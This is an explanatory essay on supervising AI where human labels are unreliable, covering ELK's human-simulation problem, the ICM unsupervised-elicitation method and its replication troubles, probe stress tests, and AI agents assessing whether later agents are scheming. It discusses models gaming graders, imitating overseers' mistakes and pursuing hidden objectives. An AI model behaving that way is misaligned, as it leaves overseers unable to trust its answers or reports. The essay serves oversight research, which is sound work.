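The reply assumes that models trained on good labels for easy tasks most naturally learn to be helpful, honest and harmless, but that this behaviour doesn't fully carry over to hard tasks. Reliable labels for hard tasks are impractical to get. Unreliable ones are practical to get and bring out most of a model's ability, but models most naturally learn from them to game the grader. A method with no outside labels might bring out the same ability without that incentive, as long as it also leads models to learn the most natural lesson. The reply's writer found the argument fairly plausible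 overall, but called the assumptions about what models naturally learn "sketchy".

The main objection to those assumptions is that, on easy tasks, a model that gives the correct answer earns exactly the same reward as one that says what the overseer would say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of proposals for getting an AI to report what it knows, calls the first behaviour direct translation and the second human simulation. The two behaviours give different answers only where the overseer is wrong.

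Bayes's theorem makes the problem precise. Suppose a learner is deciding between two rules, C for giving the correct answer and O for giving the overseer's answer. After it sees a set of labels D, the odds are

$$\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(O\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid O)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(O)}$$

If every textbook grade is right, both rules predict every label, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The odds then stay the same whether the mathematicians supply 400 grades or 400,000, and which rule the model learns depends on the starting odds.

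Bad labels on hard tasks are worse than ambiguous labels on easy ones. Suppose the mathematicians grade 20 research proofs and get four wrong in ways that a model could predict. Rule O (imitate the overseer) predicts all 20 grades. Rule C (grade correctly), with an allowance for a 20% error rate, gives those grades a probability of 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about one in 22,000. The grades shift the odds towards Rule O by a factor of about 22,000. Training a neural network isn't exact Bayesian updating, and a small model may be unable to predict the mistakes. But the ambiguity of easy labels is a poor reason to switch to unreliable hard ones, because predictable mistakes push the model towards imitating the overseer, and easy labels don't favour either rule.

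Changing the training objective to rule out human simulation is difficult. The Alignment Research Center considered some proposals that check whether the part of the AI that answers questions could easily be adapted to other tasks that involve predicting people, as a human simulator should be. The center's counterexample is a simulator so scrambled that nobody can adapt it. If simulating a person is much simpler than reporting what the AI knows, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler, and training might still favour it.

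Tasks where people would answer wrongly but the right answer eventually becomes known provide better evidence. Wen, who was first author on the study of misled graders, points out in a forum comment that some tasks beyond human ability still have objective answers. Predicting the result of an experiment is one such task. If experts expect a drug to work and the trial then fails, a model that simulates the experts gets the label wrong. A few dozen surprising results would be strong evidence against rule O.

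They would not settle everything, because a model could learn to predict what the records will show, including their errors, rather than what is true. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training a model to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design good ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model may just learn what those tests measure.

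evhub suggests looking to the history of science, in which people have repeatedly converged on truths that nobody knew beforehand. One commenter doubted that scientific institutions reward honesty well, and credited much of their success to selecting people who are unusually honest already. If that is right, copying the institutions would not be enough to make a model truthful.

### Labels from the model itself

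An overseer could also leave human judgment of individual answers out of training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose a method for doing this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of true/false labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, then uses those labels for training. The score for a set of labels D is

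$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labels}) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can guess the label $y_i$ of each example $x_i$ after seeing all the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true. α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose four solutions need labels and α is 50. If the model gives each label in a set a 90% probability after seeing the other three, the first term is 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21. If it gives each label only a 50% probability, the term is about −139. The search will favour the first set, which probably follows some concept the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. Labelling every solution true would also make the labels very predictable, so the method needs the penalty for contradictions.

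Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes those that lower it, which helps the search escape a bad start. It becomes stricter as it goes on. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by one point has a 90% chance of being kept at the start, but less than 50% after 1,000 steps.

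These are the resulting accuracies, in per cent, for Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters:

| Task | With outside labels | With ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | 78.1 (correct labels) | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (correct labels) | 90.9 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 (one person's labels) | 68.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 (correct labels) | 79.7 |

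The last task resembles work beyond human ability, because five people were only about 60% accurate on it. Labels from those people would have limited the model's performance, but ICM drew out nearly as much of the model's ability as correct labels could. The chatbot result is harder to interpret. The test answers were the majority choices of four people, so the score measures agreement with people, including any mistakes they share.

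Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They decided that the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because it can't find a preference that isn't already prominent in the model. ICM might recover mathematicians' idea of a valid proof, which appears many times in the model's training data, but it wouldn't recover a house rule about how much detail a proof needs.

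They then tried ICM in Anthropic's production system. A pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as high on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, though higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. These scores came from another grader rather than from known answers, so they can't rule out shared mistakes. The forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes an earlier version of the work that used Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reports that the assistant outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

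### What follow-up work found

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that simpler methods come close to ICM. On GSM8K and Alpaca, training a model on its own first guesses, with contradictions removed, worked almost as well as training it on correct labels, but this method fell short on TruthfulQA. The paper also tests bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round serve as examples in the prompt for the next.

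They had trouble reproducing ICM, as did other researchers they talked to. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of its labels for Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. An overseer without correct labels couldn't have known when to stop.

Leaked labels may also have raised the TruthfulQA score. The consistency rule for that dataset required two answers to have the same label whenever their correct labels were the same. If a question has several false answers, the method must label them all true or all false, so one obviously false answer reveals that the others are false too. An overseer without correct labels could not supply this rule.

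These methods also seem limited to eliciting what a model already knows. Wen and colleagues used 2,000 to 3,000 training examples per task. Shrivastava and colleagues used more than ten times as many on GSM8K and Alpaca, and gained about ten percentage points from correct labels. The methods without labels improved much less, and some fell to near chance. With that much data, the models were probably learning something new from the correct labels.

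In the discussion under the forum post on ICM, one participant who had mentored follow-up work became more sceptical that mutual predictability explains the method's success. The most important test for an overseer, also raised in that discussion, is a situation where an AI knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. ICM doesn't rule out human simulation in that situation, because "what most people would say" is also a coherent concept, and its labels would predict each other very well.

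### Misleading features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Canavan and colleagues built tests for these weaknesses and applied them both to methods that train on easy tasks and to methods that use no labels. They gave each method unlabelled hard examples, labelled easy examples or both, and used the answers to the hard examples only for scoring. They replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

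Most of the other methods were linear probes. One was trained to find a direction in the model's activations that gave a claim and its opposite confident, opposite scores. Another used the direction along which the two differed most. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would pick out truth in general.

The first set of tests added misleading features. Each GSM8K problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt stated that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Changing the punctuation of a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than two. The professor's opinion probably had a larger effect because it was more prominent in the model.

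The researchers asked whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the researchers asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched the comments' toxicity at least as closely as their explicitness.

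The second set of tests used unbalanced data. A model had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a safe sequence ranked above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. The probe was trained only on number comparisons, so the imbalance could not affect it. Easy labels worked surprisingly well here, since comparing numbers has little to do with computer security. But the same probe reached only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

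Imbalance was not always harmful. On GSM8K, the two unsupervised probes did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right. An overseer with unlabelled data wouldn't know which situation applied.

The third set mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. The researchers measured this as

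$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

where G is the set of scores for the mathematics and X is an equal mixture of both kinds of score. If the two kinds have the same average but the mathematics scores vary nine times as much, the result is 90%. If they have the same distribution, it is 50%. Every method without hard labels stayed below 60%, even though some ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. An overseer therefore couldn't use confidence to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't.

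Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining methods would help, but no combination did reliably well across the three challenges. One combination trained a single probe on both the easy labels and the consistency of the unlabelled hard examples. Others pooled 128 or 256 probes and weighted them by how well they did on the easy task or by whether their outputs matched the group's. Combining methods did help in some cases, and pools built from the main directions of variation were the only methods that followed factual accuracy better than political leaning.

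The tests covered only models that answered immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and only methods that did not fine-tune the model. Mixing school mathematics with politics is also artificial, and some probes just learned to tell the two sources apart. The tests did, however, give unsupervised probes an advantage. These probes find a scale but not which end of it means "true", and the researchers used the correct answers to decide. An overseer without those answers might get the scale backwards.

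A reply under Shrivastava and colleagues' post similarly says that training only on easy examples with known answers doesn't work that well in practice if the hard examples are different enough. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail silently when nobody can check its results, for instance if an overseer used it to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

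### Supervising research that people can't evaluate

AI companies already use models for research, including AI safety research, and much of this work lacks a clear test of success. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next generation of agents is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers release the new agents, which then help to assess the generation after them.

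Running experiments is easier to supervise than deciding what they imply about a model in situations that nobody can safely test. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a similar distinction between empirical and conceptual research. In his view, having people think about a conceptual result is a comparatively weak check on it. He argues that automating empirical research could still help a great deal with conceptual research, since AIs could run many tests of oversight methods.

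Combining the results can go wrong even if each is sound. Suppose an overseer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, then reads ten favourable papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the papers would have looked equally favourable whether or not the model was scheming. The probability is then about 9%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

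AI agents may make this problem worse because copies of one model share training data and ways of reasoning. Agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

The agents could also end up choosing how to measure their own success. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, people defined the score and knew the answers it was based on. If agents define the score themselves, a hidden flaw in it will affect all later work that relies on it.

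Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test oversight methods before relying on them. One is to use tasks that experts can grade and non-experts can't. For example, undergraduates could supervise a model on research proofs while mathematicians secretly grade the results. The other is to use research completed after a model's training data ends, so that researchers know the conclusion and the model doesn't. Both would let researchers measure a transfer gap on tasks that their stand-in overseers can't judge. But to apply the results to tasks that nobody can grade, researchers would still need a theory of how models generalise, or a willingness to extrapolate.

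They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people could check properly. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these experiments, and the more accurate its predictions, the higher the experiments would score. People would have less to read, but a high score would only show that the original conclusions can be predicted from the experiments, and those conclusions could still be wrong.

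Even when people can do a task, comparing a model with them takes more expert time as tasks get longer. If a task takes a skilled person 30 hours, 100 hours of expert time is enough for only three human attempts. If it takes 300 hours, even one attempt would need three times that much expert time.
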